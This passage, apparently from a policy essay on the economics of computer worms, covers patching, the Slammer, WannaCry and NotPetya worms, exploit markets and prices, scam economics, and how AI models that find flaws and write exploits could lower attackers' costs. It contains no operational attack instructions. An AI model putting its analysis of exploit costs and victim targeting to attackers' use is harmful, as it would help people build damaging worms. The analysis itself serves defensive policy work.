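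The legal remedies also differ. Under total effort, Varian would fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, which for a flaw in widely used software is probably its maker. Under weakest link, he finds that a negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. A deadline for installing critical patches could be such a standard. In the example, even the $50 owner would have a reason to meet a standard of 75%.

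Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels the defender's unit for unit. The side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit then prevails. If the attacker's effort costs almost nothing, the defender has to work at full capacity all the time. Attempts and patches do not cancel in this way, because once a patch closes a flaw, a million attempts on it fail just as one would. The model therefore does not support the argument that copying favors the attacker.

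### Can protection deter attackers?

Worms are mostly untargeted: their authors release them without choosing each victim. Fabrizi, Lippert and Rodrigues-Neto (2016), in *Attack, defense, and the market for protection*, model attacks of this kind, including their spread from one unprotected victim to another. An attacker attacks if the gain from success is greater than a penalty that rises with the share of defenders who have protection, because more attempts then fail. A defender buys protection if

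s·δ > p

where s is the loss from an attack, δ is the defender's exposure and p is the price of protection. When more people buy protection, δ falls for everyone, partly because fewer victims pass the attack on and partly because some attackers give up.

In their model, supplying protection has a development cost and a cost per user, which correspond to G and d. Both fall as attackers give up, since suppliers then have fewer kinds of attack to guard against. Fabrizi and colleagues call this "economies of use". Unlike economies of scale, which come from producing more copies whether or not anyone uses them, economies of use arise only when people use the protection. If the cost per user is zero, protecting one more person lowers the total cost.

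Even so, the market supplies too little protection. Buyers ignore the benefit to other people, who become safer and so are willing to pay less for protection themselves. A monopolist charges more than is best for society. If the government pays the development cost and many firms compete to supply the service, the price is still too high. If it pays a monopolist's development cost, the result can be worse than no subsidy, because the monopolist no longer saves money by deterring attackers. The model therefore gives little support to paying for G while leaving d to the market.

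Deterrence is likely to be weaker against worms, because the victims' computers make the attempts and a worm's author loses very little when a copy fails to enter a protected machine. Wide protection can still deter an author by leaving too few open hosts for them to recover F, as in the earlier example, where blocking more than 90% of attempts was enough. Deterrence works least well against the worms that are cheapest to develop, such as those that reuse a leaked exploit, because their authors have much less to recover. Fabrizi and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations, which show how these effects interact but not how large they are in practice.

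### AI and the shared cost

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory. Its cost is shared, because one proof covers every identical copy of the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in such methods, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Verification had previously taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software.

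Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. No person could check that much, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program, itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, so an AI model that makes a mistake only has to try again. He expected this to change the economics of verification completely.

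EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points that test programs use, with inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes and memory errors under those conditions, but a program that sends a password to the wrong person without crashing could still pass.

Verification lowers d only indirectly, because a server with the old version of a library is no safer until somebody installs the verified one. But if the proof rules out ten flaws that would each have needed a patch, the owner installs one update instead of ten. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends verifying small, widely used programs and making concrete plans to get them adopted.

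AI has lowered the cost of finding flaws more quickly than the cost of fixing them. Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Some of the disclosures were presumably recent, so the share may rise. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would already count as closed, because a defender has found them.

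Checking the reports takes time as well. In its first update on Glasswing, a security project with partner organizations, Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software. People had carefully assessed 1,752 of them, fewer than 30%, and 90.6% of those were valid. So the checkers wasted little time on false alarms, but they probably still had thousands of real flaws left to check.

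*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Leaving them unfixed became dangerous in 2026, when the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. Less than a month after the PHP update, Oracle released a security update for Java after Calif had used AI to find a flaw there too, and US authorities urged organizations to install the update. An owner who uses both languages had to pay d twice. Making flaws cheaper to find can therefore raise the total cost of installing updates for some time, even if it eventually leaves fewer flaws to find.

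### Organizations that patch late

Some organizations pay d very late or never. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that much of the debate over AI and security overlooks them. It cites a 2025 UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Businesses may not follow their own policies, so the first figure doesn't measure how long machines stay unpatched.

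Finding every system that needs a patch can be harder than installing it, as it was at the credit reporting company Equifax in 2017. On March 6, the makers of Apache Struts, software that Equifax used for its web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff began patching immediately and thought they had finished within days. But they had missed one application in an old part of the system. Attackers broke in through it on May 13 and went unnoticed for 76 days while they took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax later paid at least $380 million in compensation.

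Equifax had relied on employees to know which software ran where. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching tools and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it. The cost of an inventory is shared across a company's machines, and having one makes every later patch cheaper. The attack was not a worm, but it is a good example of Varian's weakest link, since patching other machines did not protect the people whose records were on the one Equifax missed.

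Patching late can be reasonable for a business that attackers are unlikely to notice. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1% and the loss would be $100,000, it isn't worth spending more than $1,000 a year to remove the risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many companies have been safe because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. It predicts that AI will change this by making each attack cheaper and by shortening the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working exploit. If the yearly chance rises to 10%, the same business should be willing to spend up to $10,000 a year. Worms were always an exception, because they don't need a skilled person to decide that a small company is worth attacking.

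The PHP flaws severely tested how quickly owners can respond. A working exploit was already public when the update came out, so even a business that met a two-week deadline would have been exposed for up to two weeks. Yet Whittaker reported nine days later that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. They had unusual help, including warnings from security agencies, worldwide news coverage and Cloudflare's filters. The owner of an old internet camera is unlikely to hear of a flaw in it, and the manufacturer may have stopped making updates.

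## Computer worms with a built-in exploit

Microsoft released a patch for SQL Server, its database software, about six months before the Slammer worm appeared on January 25, 2003, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Slammer carried one exploit for one flaw and could enter a machine without anyone clicking on anything. Worms of this type are the strongest example for the argument that copying favors the attacker, because the author's work is finished before the release and infected machines then spread the worm.

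### Slammer and the cost of finding hosts

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs Slammer's spread using packets (small units of data) that the worm sent to monitored networks. One was an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where almost any arriving packet had to come from a machine trying addresses blindly. The monitored networks received packets from 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from contacting these networks. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The number infected by Code Red had taken 37 minutes to double.

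Slammer tried internet addresses at random. About 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so the worm had to try an average of about 57,000 addresses to find its first victim.

The measured speed gives a rough check on this figure. Moore and colleagues estimate that each early copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second and infected about seven machines per minute, or one for every 34,000 tries. That rate would fit a total of about 125,000 vulnerable machines, and they say the worm may have infected considerably more than 75,000.

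Each try was a single 404-byte packet, so 57,000 tries came to 23 megabytes. An infected machine sent that many in about 14 seconds, over a connection its owner paid for. The worm's author had to start only the first copy, and at the peak, infected machines together sent more than 55 million packets, or about 22 gigabytes, per second.

The search would have been cheap even if Slammer's author had paid for it. At a hypothetical price of $1 per gigabyte, trying every address once would have cost about $1,700, or just over two cents per vulnerable machine. The fast fiber-optic line that Staniford and colleagues described in 2002 could have tried them all in two hours. Replication made the search about 12 times faster and moved the cost to the victims. It also removed any reason to limit the number of packets. Slammer kept scanning even though, at its peak rate, it sent as many packets as there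 are internet addresses in less than 80 seconds.

A worm that picks addresses at random needs more tries to find each new host as vulnerable hosts become rare, because more of its tries reach machines that are already infected or patched, or addresses with no machine. The table shows this effect for a worm like Slammer.

| Vulnerable machines not yet infected | Average tries to find one | Time for one copy at 4,000 tries per second |
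|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 57,000 | 14 seconds |
| 20,000 | 215,000 | 54 seconds |
| 7,500 | 573,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| 750 | 5.7 million | 24 minutes |

When only 7,500 of the 75,000 machines are left to infect, finding one takes ten times as many tries as at the start, but by then 67,500 copies are searching. Moore and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, less popular software had become a plausible target. They estimate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour, though attackers had previously considered so few machines not worth scanning for.

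Slammer's spread slowed because its copies filled the networks with packets and new copies had to compete with old ones for bandwidth, not because its author ran out of money. Slammer had no instructions to destroy or steal anything, but this traffic led airlines to cancel flights and disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the terminals that emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter data.

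By writing the patch, Microsoft had already done the part of the work that served all defenders. Within an hour of Slammer's release, many network operators began to block the type of packet it used. This caused little disruption because few critical services needed such packets. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking cut the unwanted traffic but did not limit the number of infections, because it began after the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues had argued a year earlier that people could not respond quickly enough to worms of this kind, so the response would have to be automatic.

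The first three premises hold well for Slammer. F was probably small, since the program was only 376 bytes long and someone else had found the flaw. The marginal cost c was too close to zero to measure, and every owner had to install the patch. The fourth premise is doubtful if it refers to the author's gain, because the worm had no way to make money, although it did cause more harm as it spread.

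### WannaCry and NotPetya: a fixed cost that others paid

The US National Security Agency developed an exploit called EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for at least five years to spy on selected targets. It worked against a file-sharing feature of Windows and gave the attacker complete control of a machine. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, along with other NSA tools, and published it on April 14, 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. North Korea's WannaCry appeared on May 12 and Russia's NotPetya on June 27, and both used EternalBlue.

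We can only guess how much of F the leak saved WannaCry's developers, but "most of it" is a reasonable guess. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start from press accounts that NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Nobody has said how many analysts there were, so they estimate the cost at $182,000 for one, $546,000 for three and $910,000 for five. For the rest of WannaCry, they estimate 3 to 25 months of one person's work, with 12 months as the middle case. If three analysts worked for a year and the rest took 12 months, the NSA did three quarters of the total work. Other combinations from the same ranges put its share anywhere from about a third to 95%.

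The leak could have helped North Korea and Russia either because they were unable to develop such an exploit or because they had their own and did not want to use it up on a worm. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably have developed one and are less sure about North Korea.

The ransomware worm WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours. The attackers behind NotPetya first broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that about 80% of Ukrainian companies used. From there the worm spread inside each company's network but did not search the wider internet. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, even some that had been patched. An owner who had spent d on patching could therefore still lose everything because a colleague had not, which is Varian's weakest-link case. NotPetya infected roughly 670,000 machines, three quarters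 of them in Ukraine, and wiped their data.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure has better support. It rests mainly on an academic study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and estimated another $7.3 billion by comparing their customers and suppliers with similar firms. That study understates the damage by leaving out Ukrainian victims, and may overstate it by counting lost sales that competitors picked up. A rougher method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy, gives $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, they extrapolate from one study of English hospitals and give a range of $1 billion to $4 billion, but they say they have little confidence in the result.

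Even the low figures are far above what the attackers spent, so an attacker whose only aim is harm gets a lot of damage for the money. If the NotPetya attackers had bought an exploit for $7 million, it would have cost them about $10 per infected machine, compared with about $17,000 of damage per machine.

An attacker who wanted income would have done much worse. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000, or roughly $1.09 per infected machine. At that rate, an attacker who had paid $1 million for the exploit would have needed 920,000 infections to recover the money, four times as many as WannaCry caused in its first seven hours. Errors in WannaCry's code made it hard to match payments to victims, so a worm with a working payment system would have earned more. As written, though, WannaCry could make a profit only because its authors got the exploit for free.

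### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry soon stopped spreading because its creators made a mistake. Before encrypting a machine's files, each copy checked whether a web page existed at a meaningless address, and left the files alone if it did. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it for a small fee. From then on, new copies worldwide found the page and did not encrypt anything.

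In the cost ratio, this defense had a tiny G and a d of zero. Owners did not have to install anything or even know about the attack. The defense was possible because all the copies were identical and so shared the same weakness. Kryptos Logic, the company where Hutchins worked, claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, a figure that counts some machines more than once.

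It did not protect quite everyone, because some companies and internet providers blocked the address, which they associated with the worm. Copies of the worm on their networks could not reach the page, so they went on encrypting files.

Defenders can't rely on attackers to leave such a switch in their programs. Halstead and Righetti point out that AI could help attackers avoid this kind of error. To estimate what would have happened without the switch, they note that infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that pace, WannaCry would have reached 24 million machines in another eight hours. If no one had installed the patch, it would have reached all 400 million or so vulnerable machines in 13 hours. At a constant cost per machine, the damage would then have been $3.9 trillion, which they reject as much too high.

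The worm's growth would have slowed as uninfected machines became scarce, giving owners more time to disconnect or patch them. Damage also does not rise in proportion to infections. A company that loses a tenth of its computers may have to stop work anyway, so losing the rest adds less damage. The methods for cleaning the first million machines also work for the next million. Premise 4 therefore holds for harm only in a weak form, in which more hosts mean more harm but each additional host may add less.

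For comparison, Halstead and Righetti cite three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019 for a ransomware worm that arrives by email. In these scenarios, the worm reaches at least 30 million computers and costs the world economy $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have done damage on the order of $100 billion. Security has improved since then, and they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a major worm today.

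In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson made an earlier estimate of $50 billion for the worst plausible worm attack on the United States, one aimed at widely used Windows services. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, called the calculation crude and said it was meant to help society decide how much to invest against worms. The estimate is fairly close to those in the Lloyd's scenarios, given that it covers one country and they cover the world. In the 22 years since, the worst actual worm has probably done about a fifth as much damage as Weaver and Paxson estimated, spread over many countries. That is somewhat reassuring about how often worst cases happen, but much less so about how bad one could be, given how WannaCry ended.

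### What an exploit costs

Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that works without any action by the user, gives the attacker administrator-level control or better, and is effective against more than 10 million systems. EternalBlue met all of these conditions. They collected prices for similar exploits in three markets:

| Seller's market | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
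| Rewards from software makers ("bug bounties") | An exploit for one type of device or system | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Brokers who resell to governments | An elite exploit | $1 million to $7 million |
| Surveillance companies | Use of spyware on one person's device | $100,000 to $800,000 per device |

Most of the rewards in the first row are for exploits that work on too few machines to meet the elite standard. In the last row, the buyer never receives the exploit. The broker prices are therefore the best guide to F for an attacker who has to buy an exploit.

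Developing an exploit appears to cost less than buying one. Halstead and Righetti use the EternalBlue calculation to suggest a development cost of $100,000 to $1 million. This range leaves out the salaries of people who searched for a flaw and found nothing, which the price of a successful exploit has to cover. The development cost also understates F for an attacker who has developed an elite exploit. Someone who could sell an exploit for $5 million gives up that money by putting it into a worm, because the first defender to catch the worm can expose the flaw.

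Exploit prices have risen, with the broker Crowdfense raising its highest offer from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. EternalBlue was enough by itself to give an attacker control of a computer, but an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four exploits to get the same control. Higher prices could also mean that buyers have more to gain, because hackers can now reach much more money. But the need for several exploits suggests that the work itself has become harder.

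Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit is the main obstacle to a damaging worm, and their best evidence is the timing. The only two major worms since 2009 both appeared within about ten weeks of a leak of elite exploits. A third worm, EternalRocks, came out about a month after the leak and used seven of its NSA tools, but it did no damage and its author soon shut it down.

The same events are also evidence against a simple version of this claim. For a few weeks in 2017, the exploit added almost nothing to F, because anyone could download EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone, and they think it very likely that at least one would release a destructive worm if able to. None did anything on the scale of WannaCry, and even North Korea's programmers made serious errors. The rest of the work must have been hard too, at least in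 the short time before most owners had patched. Halstead and Righetti's median estimate is that an individual professional, given an elite exploit and a year, would have an 8% chance of completing a data-damaging worm, while the experts they surveyed put the chance at about zero.

Elite exploits may also be unnecessary. An attacker could combine several weaker exploits, use a worm that needs people to click, as most early worms did, or build one that devises its own way into each machine. Halstead and Righetti's estimates exclude all of these, so they cover only part of the risk from worms.

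### Why individuals stopped launching large worms

Between 1999 and 2004, people working for neither a government nor a large criminal group could infect millions of computers. The ILOVEYOU email worm of 2000 reached about 50 million. Writing it was two weeks' work for one person, according to one published estimate. At the salary and overhead that Halstead and Righetti assume for an NSA analyst, that work would cost about $7,000, or roughly 0.014 cents per infected computer.

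The paper lists 17 major worms, using a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, and it attributes eight of those to individuals, though five of these attributions are uncertain. Of the four later worms, criminal groups launched two, in 2007 and 2008, and states launched the other two, in 2017.

The marginal cost of infecting another machine was zero for both ILOVEYOU and WannaCry, but defenders raised the fixed cost, mainly through shared defenses. Most early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that soon removed more than 90% of unwanted messages. That year the company also began to release patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

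After that, an author could no longer count on people opening an attachment or on machines with old, well-known flaws. A worm now needed an exploit that worked without a click, against a flaw that most owners had not yet patched. This raised F from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands or millions. The security researchers whose categories Halstead and Righetti adopt put the budget for an operation at up to $10,000 for an individual professional and up to $1 million for a group of ten experienced hackers. The first budget would cover ILOVEYOU, but even the cheapest elite exploit from a broker would use up all of the second.

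Filters and updates also left attackers with fewer hosts to infect, so the higher F was divided among fewer infections. This probably discouraged criminals more than it did people who only wanted to show off their skill.

The evidence for the decline has weaknesses. Johansmeyer's dataset includes only worms publicly claimed to have caused at least $800 million in damage, and many of those claims are unreliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, damage estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Fear of prosecution and the profits from targeted attacks may also have turned attackers away from worms. Still, Halstead and Righetti have independent counts of infected machines for most of the early cases, and they found no reason to think that damage claims were more exaggerated before 2005 than after. They conclude that the decline is real and that better security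 explains why less skilled attackers disappeared.

For more than a decade, defenders stopped most worms by keeping F high, without raising the cost of each additional infection. But this approach protects everyone only while F stays high. In 2017, F fell for a few weeks, and two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record followed.

### If AI makes exploits cheap

A leak makes particular exploits free until owners patch the flaws, but an AI model that can write new exploits could keep F low for much longer. To estimate the effect, Halstead and Righetti defined a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits by working alone and full-time for three months. They assume that the models are open-weight and have no safeguards against misuse, unless they specify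 otherwise. By their count of individual professionals, 25% would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

They then surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including only 4 experts. With so few experts, one or two more answers could change their medians a great deal. The experts were also chosen partly because they were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

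Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, p is the probability that its members are able to launch a data-damaging worm in a given year, multiplied by the probability that at least one of them would want to. The chance of at least one attack is then

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage is this chance multiplied by the damage from one attack. For example, if p is 20% for one class, 10% for another and zero for the rest, the chance of an attack is 28%. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the expected damage is $14 billion a year.

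Based on estimates from the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, the scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first major worm. The three groups' totals are similar, but their underlying estimates differ. The authors put the chance that any skilled criminal group would want to launch such a worm in a given year at 4%, while the median superforecaster puts it at 90%. The authors also supplied the damage figures for all three groups, which explains some of the agreement. In retrospect, the authors would have preferred a model that included the number of attackers in each class. The omission matters because the scenario's main effect is to increase the number of capable attackers.

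The median expert estimated a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 under the scenario, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster estimated 15%, three times the chance without it. But both groups also estimated that all such worms together would cause $10 billion or more in damage a year even without better AI. The record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call the higher baseline implausible. The relative increase is probably more informative than the dollar amounts, since people who misjudge the level of a risk may still have a sensible view of what would raise it.

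Letting defenders use a new model first is one way to keep F high for attackers a little longer. The survey described a policy that would give four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters unrestricted access for four months before the model was released for anyone to download. The median respondent in both groups expected this to reduce the risk compared with immediate release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so much software to check and so many flaws to fix. Others argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

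Their doubts about timing seem reasonable. Within the four months, defenders would have to find the flaws, write the patches and get people to install them. Halstead and Righetti think it takes between two weeks and three months just for 90% of users of popular software to install a patch. A head start would help most with flaws that defenders find in the first few weeks, and very little with devices that never receive updates.

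The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, according to the report's summary, though its later discussion gives 2030 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for flaws in Firefox after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. They worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. The later Mythos model produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also developed an exploit that gave complete control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. This exploit fell short of an elite exploit only because too few machines run FreeBSD.

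Specialists with large computing budgets obtained these results, whereas the scenario involves moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic also gave Mythos only to vetted organizations at first. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would meet their definition. If such a model cut the cost of an elite exploit to $50,000, a worm that earned as little per machine as WannaCry would break even at about 46,000 infections, fewer than Slammer caused in ten minutes.

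## Costs that grow with the number of victims

A worm that earns $1.09 per machine breaks even at about 46,000 infections only if collecting the money costs its author nothing. Usually somebody has to decide which victims are worth pursuing, bargain with them, receive the payments and disguise where the money came from. For an attacker who wants secrets or lasting access, every infected machine is another place where someone may notice the attack. Infection itself can be free in both cases, but these other costs either raise c, contrary to premise 2, or stop the attacker's gains from growing with n, contrary to premise 4.

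### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, looked for the explanation in attackers' costs. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it reaches, and non-scalable if each person takes extra effort. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, a scalable attack satisfies

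C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

while the cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to N.

If C(N) = F + cN, the same attack can be scalable at one size and non-scalable at another. Suppose F is $100,000 and c is $1. Going from 1,000 hosts to 2,000 raises the total cost by 1%, but going from one million to two million raises it by 91%. The attack stops being scalable at around F/c hosts, which is 100,000 here.

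Herley compares spending $2,800 on 350 million spam emails with spending it on an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 targets. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the targeted attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to do equally well. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that targeted attacks are profitable only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can identify them. Most people are not worth an hour of the attacker's work, which helps explain why careless users so often escape harm.

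In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) counts worms among scalable attacks but denies that any attack costs nothing. If one did, he reasons, attackers would use it on every target continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Slammer came close to attacking that way in 2003, when its copies tried addresses so fast that they clogged networks. Herley's argument therefore doesn't rule out a marginal cost of about zero for infection. It is more convincing for attacks that have to make a profit, and Slammer's author had no way to profit from the worm.

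He also points out that internet users would outnumber attackers 1,000 to one even if there were two million attackers, which is a generous guess. A worm's copies can break into more machines without more attackers, but they don't add people to collect from the victims.

### Sorting the victims

An email for the "Nigerian" scam, which promises a share of a West African fortune, costs almost nothing to send. But a person then has to work on everyone who replies, and most of them will never pay, so the scam can become expensive to run. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats this as a problem of false positives, like a medical test that wrongly identifies healthy people as sick.

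Let r be the share of targets who would pay. An attacker pursues a share t of these and a share f of everyone else. The success rate is then

r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose the attacker needs a success rate of at least T to make a profit. When r and T are both small, this requires approximately

t / f ≥ T / r

If one target in 10,000 would pay and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker has to be about 500 times as likely to pursue a target who would pay as one who wouldn't. Herley compares this with mammograms, which catch about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. After decades of work, mammograms are still only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a patient with cancer as a healthy one.

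The table applies the model to a hypothetical worm that has infected a million machines. Some owners would pay $10,000, but only after bargaining with a person. The last column shows what would happen if software cut the cost of bargaining from $500 to $5 per owner.

| Owners who would pay | Whom the attacker pursues | Number pursued | Number who pay | Profit at $500 each | Profit at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
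| 100 | Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | −$499 million | −$4 million |
| 100 | 94% of payers, 6.5% of others | 65,088 | 94 | −$31.6 million | $615,000 |
| 100 | 80% of payers, 0.1% of others | 1,080 | 80 | $260,000 | $795,000 |
| 10 | 80% of payers, 0.1% of others | 1,008 | 8 | −$424,000 | $75,000 |

At $500 each, only the very accurate screen makes money, and even that one stops making money when the number of payers falls from 100 to 10. The attacker could pursue only the most promising owners, but would then miss most of those who would pay. Herley finds that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number found by a factor of 1,000. Attackers also have to find many victims before they can learn what distinguishes victims from everyone else.

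He answers the question in the title by arguing that the ridiculous story filters out skeptical people. They delete the email, so the replies come mostly from the gullible.

A worm's author may be able to choose victims more easily than a scammer can. The scammer has only a reply to judge by, whereas a copy of the worm can search the victim's files before anyone spends time on the case. Writing the search is then part of F. A ransom note also makes choosing easier, because only victims who are willing to pay need to get in touch. The cost of choosing victims is therefore a weaker objection to premise 2 for worms than for scams, at least when the infected machine holds evidence of what its owner would pay.

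### Turning access into money

Thieves can easily automate stealing bank passwords but not emptying the accounts. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. According to Herley, thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who often don't know what they are involved in, to receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule can receive only one or two transfers before the bank starts to reverse them.

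Suppose a worm steals a million passwords and the attacker can find 500 money mules. At two transfers each, the mules can empty only 1,000 accounts, so the other 999,000 passwords bring in nothing, however little they cost to steal. If each mule costs $200 to recruit, each emptied account costs at least $100. Stolen passwords sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which Herley takes as a sign that mules are the scarce resource.

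Other uses of a hacked machine also paid badly. Herley cites an estimate that a network of machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. He considered ransomware a possible alternative, though it works best on people without good backups. With ransomware, the victim sends the money, so the attacker doesn't have to raid a bank account. But the attacker still has to keep track of who has paid, as WannaCry's jumbled payments showed.

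Hiring more people to do this work is also difficult. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that the ransomware group Conti advertised jobs with demanding requirements, and that lawful software companies compete for people with the same skills. Fear of arrest deters others. A gang that wants to handle ten times as many victims may therefore have to pay more than ten times as much, in which case c rises with n.

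The paper argues that AI will remove much of this constraint by replacing human labor at many stages of an attack. In the last column of the table, where bargaining costs $5, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000, and a screen only as accurate as a mammogram is good enough. Many owners who were not worth a person's time would become worth pursuing. Even at $5 per victim, though, pursuing everyone would lose $4 million.

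But this is a prediction based on how much labor attacks needed before AI. Guan and colleagues measured only how well their AI worm could find machines, enter them and copy itself, so their zero marginal cost covers infection but not negotiation, payment or laundering. AI seems likely to cut the cost of negotiation most, since negotiation is largely writing messages, although an attacker who rents a model would still pay for the computing power used in each conversation. AI would help less with money mules, because a model can write to possible recruits but each new bank account must still be in a real person's name.

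### What an infected machine sells for

An attacker can sell the infected machines and leave the collecting to others. Around 2010, criminals could buy infections from pay-per-install services. The customer supplied a malicious program and chose the number of machines and their countries. The service installed the program, often through affiliates who infected the machines for a commission on each one.

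Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011 for *Measuring Pay-per-Install*. Each service used its own small program on infected machines to fetch customers' software. The researchers wrote imitations that fetched the software without installing it or reporting an installation, so that no affiliate would earn a commission. They sent most requests through relays in 15 countries because the services offered different programs in different places. They collected more than a million files, 9,153 of them distinct, and ran them in a closed network to identify them by their traffic. The collection included 12 of the 20 most common malware families at the time.

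According to other reports that the study cites, a thousand installations cost $100 to $180 (10 to 18 cents per machine) in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 (less than one cent per machine) in the least popular, mostly in Asia. Caballero and colleagues observe that this was cheap enough for criminals to rebuild a network of infected machines from scratch after defenders took it down.

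A buyer pays this price for each additional machine, so it is the buyer's c. A supplier who stays in business must have an average cost, F/n + c, below the price, so the supplier's c must also be below it. The marginal cost of infecting an American computer in 2010 was therefore probably less than 18 cents.

The price also limits what a worm's author can earn by selling machines. At 18 cents each, the author would need about 5.6 million sales to recover the $1 million that a broker charges for the cheapest elite exploit, and a supply that large would probably push the price down. The author could sell each machine more than once, since the services didn't promise exclusive use. But every extra program on a machine makes its owner more likely to notice a problem and clean it, which lowers the value of the earlier sales.

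Later prices are higher, but they are for a different product. In 2016, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* reported that developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation to distribute programs through commercial networks, which bundled them with other software. These programs were mostly nuisances, such as ones that insert advertisements into web pages. The prices from 2010 and 2016 show that, in a working market, the total cost of paying per host was negligible for a thousand machines but substantial for ten million. They are a poor guide to what an infected machine costs today.

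### The risk of discovery

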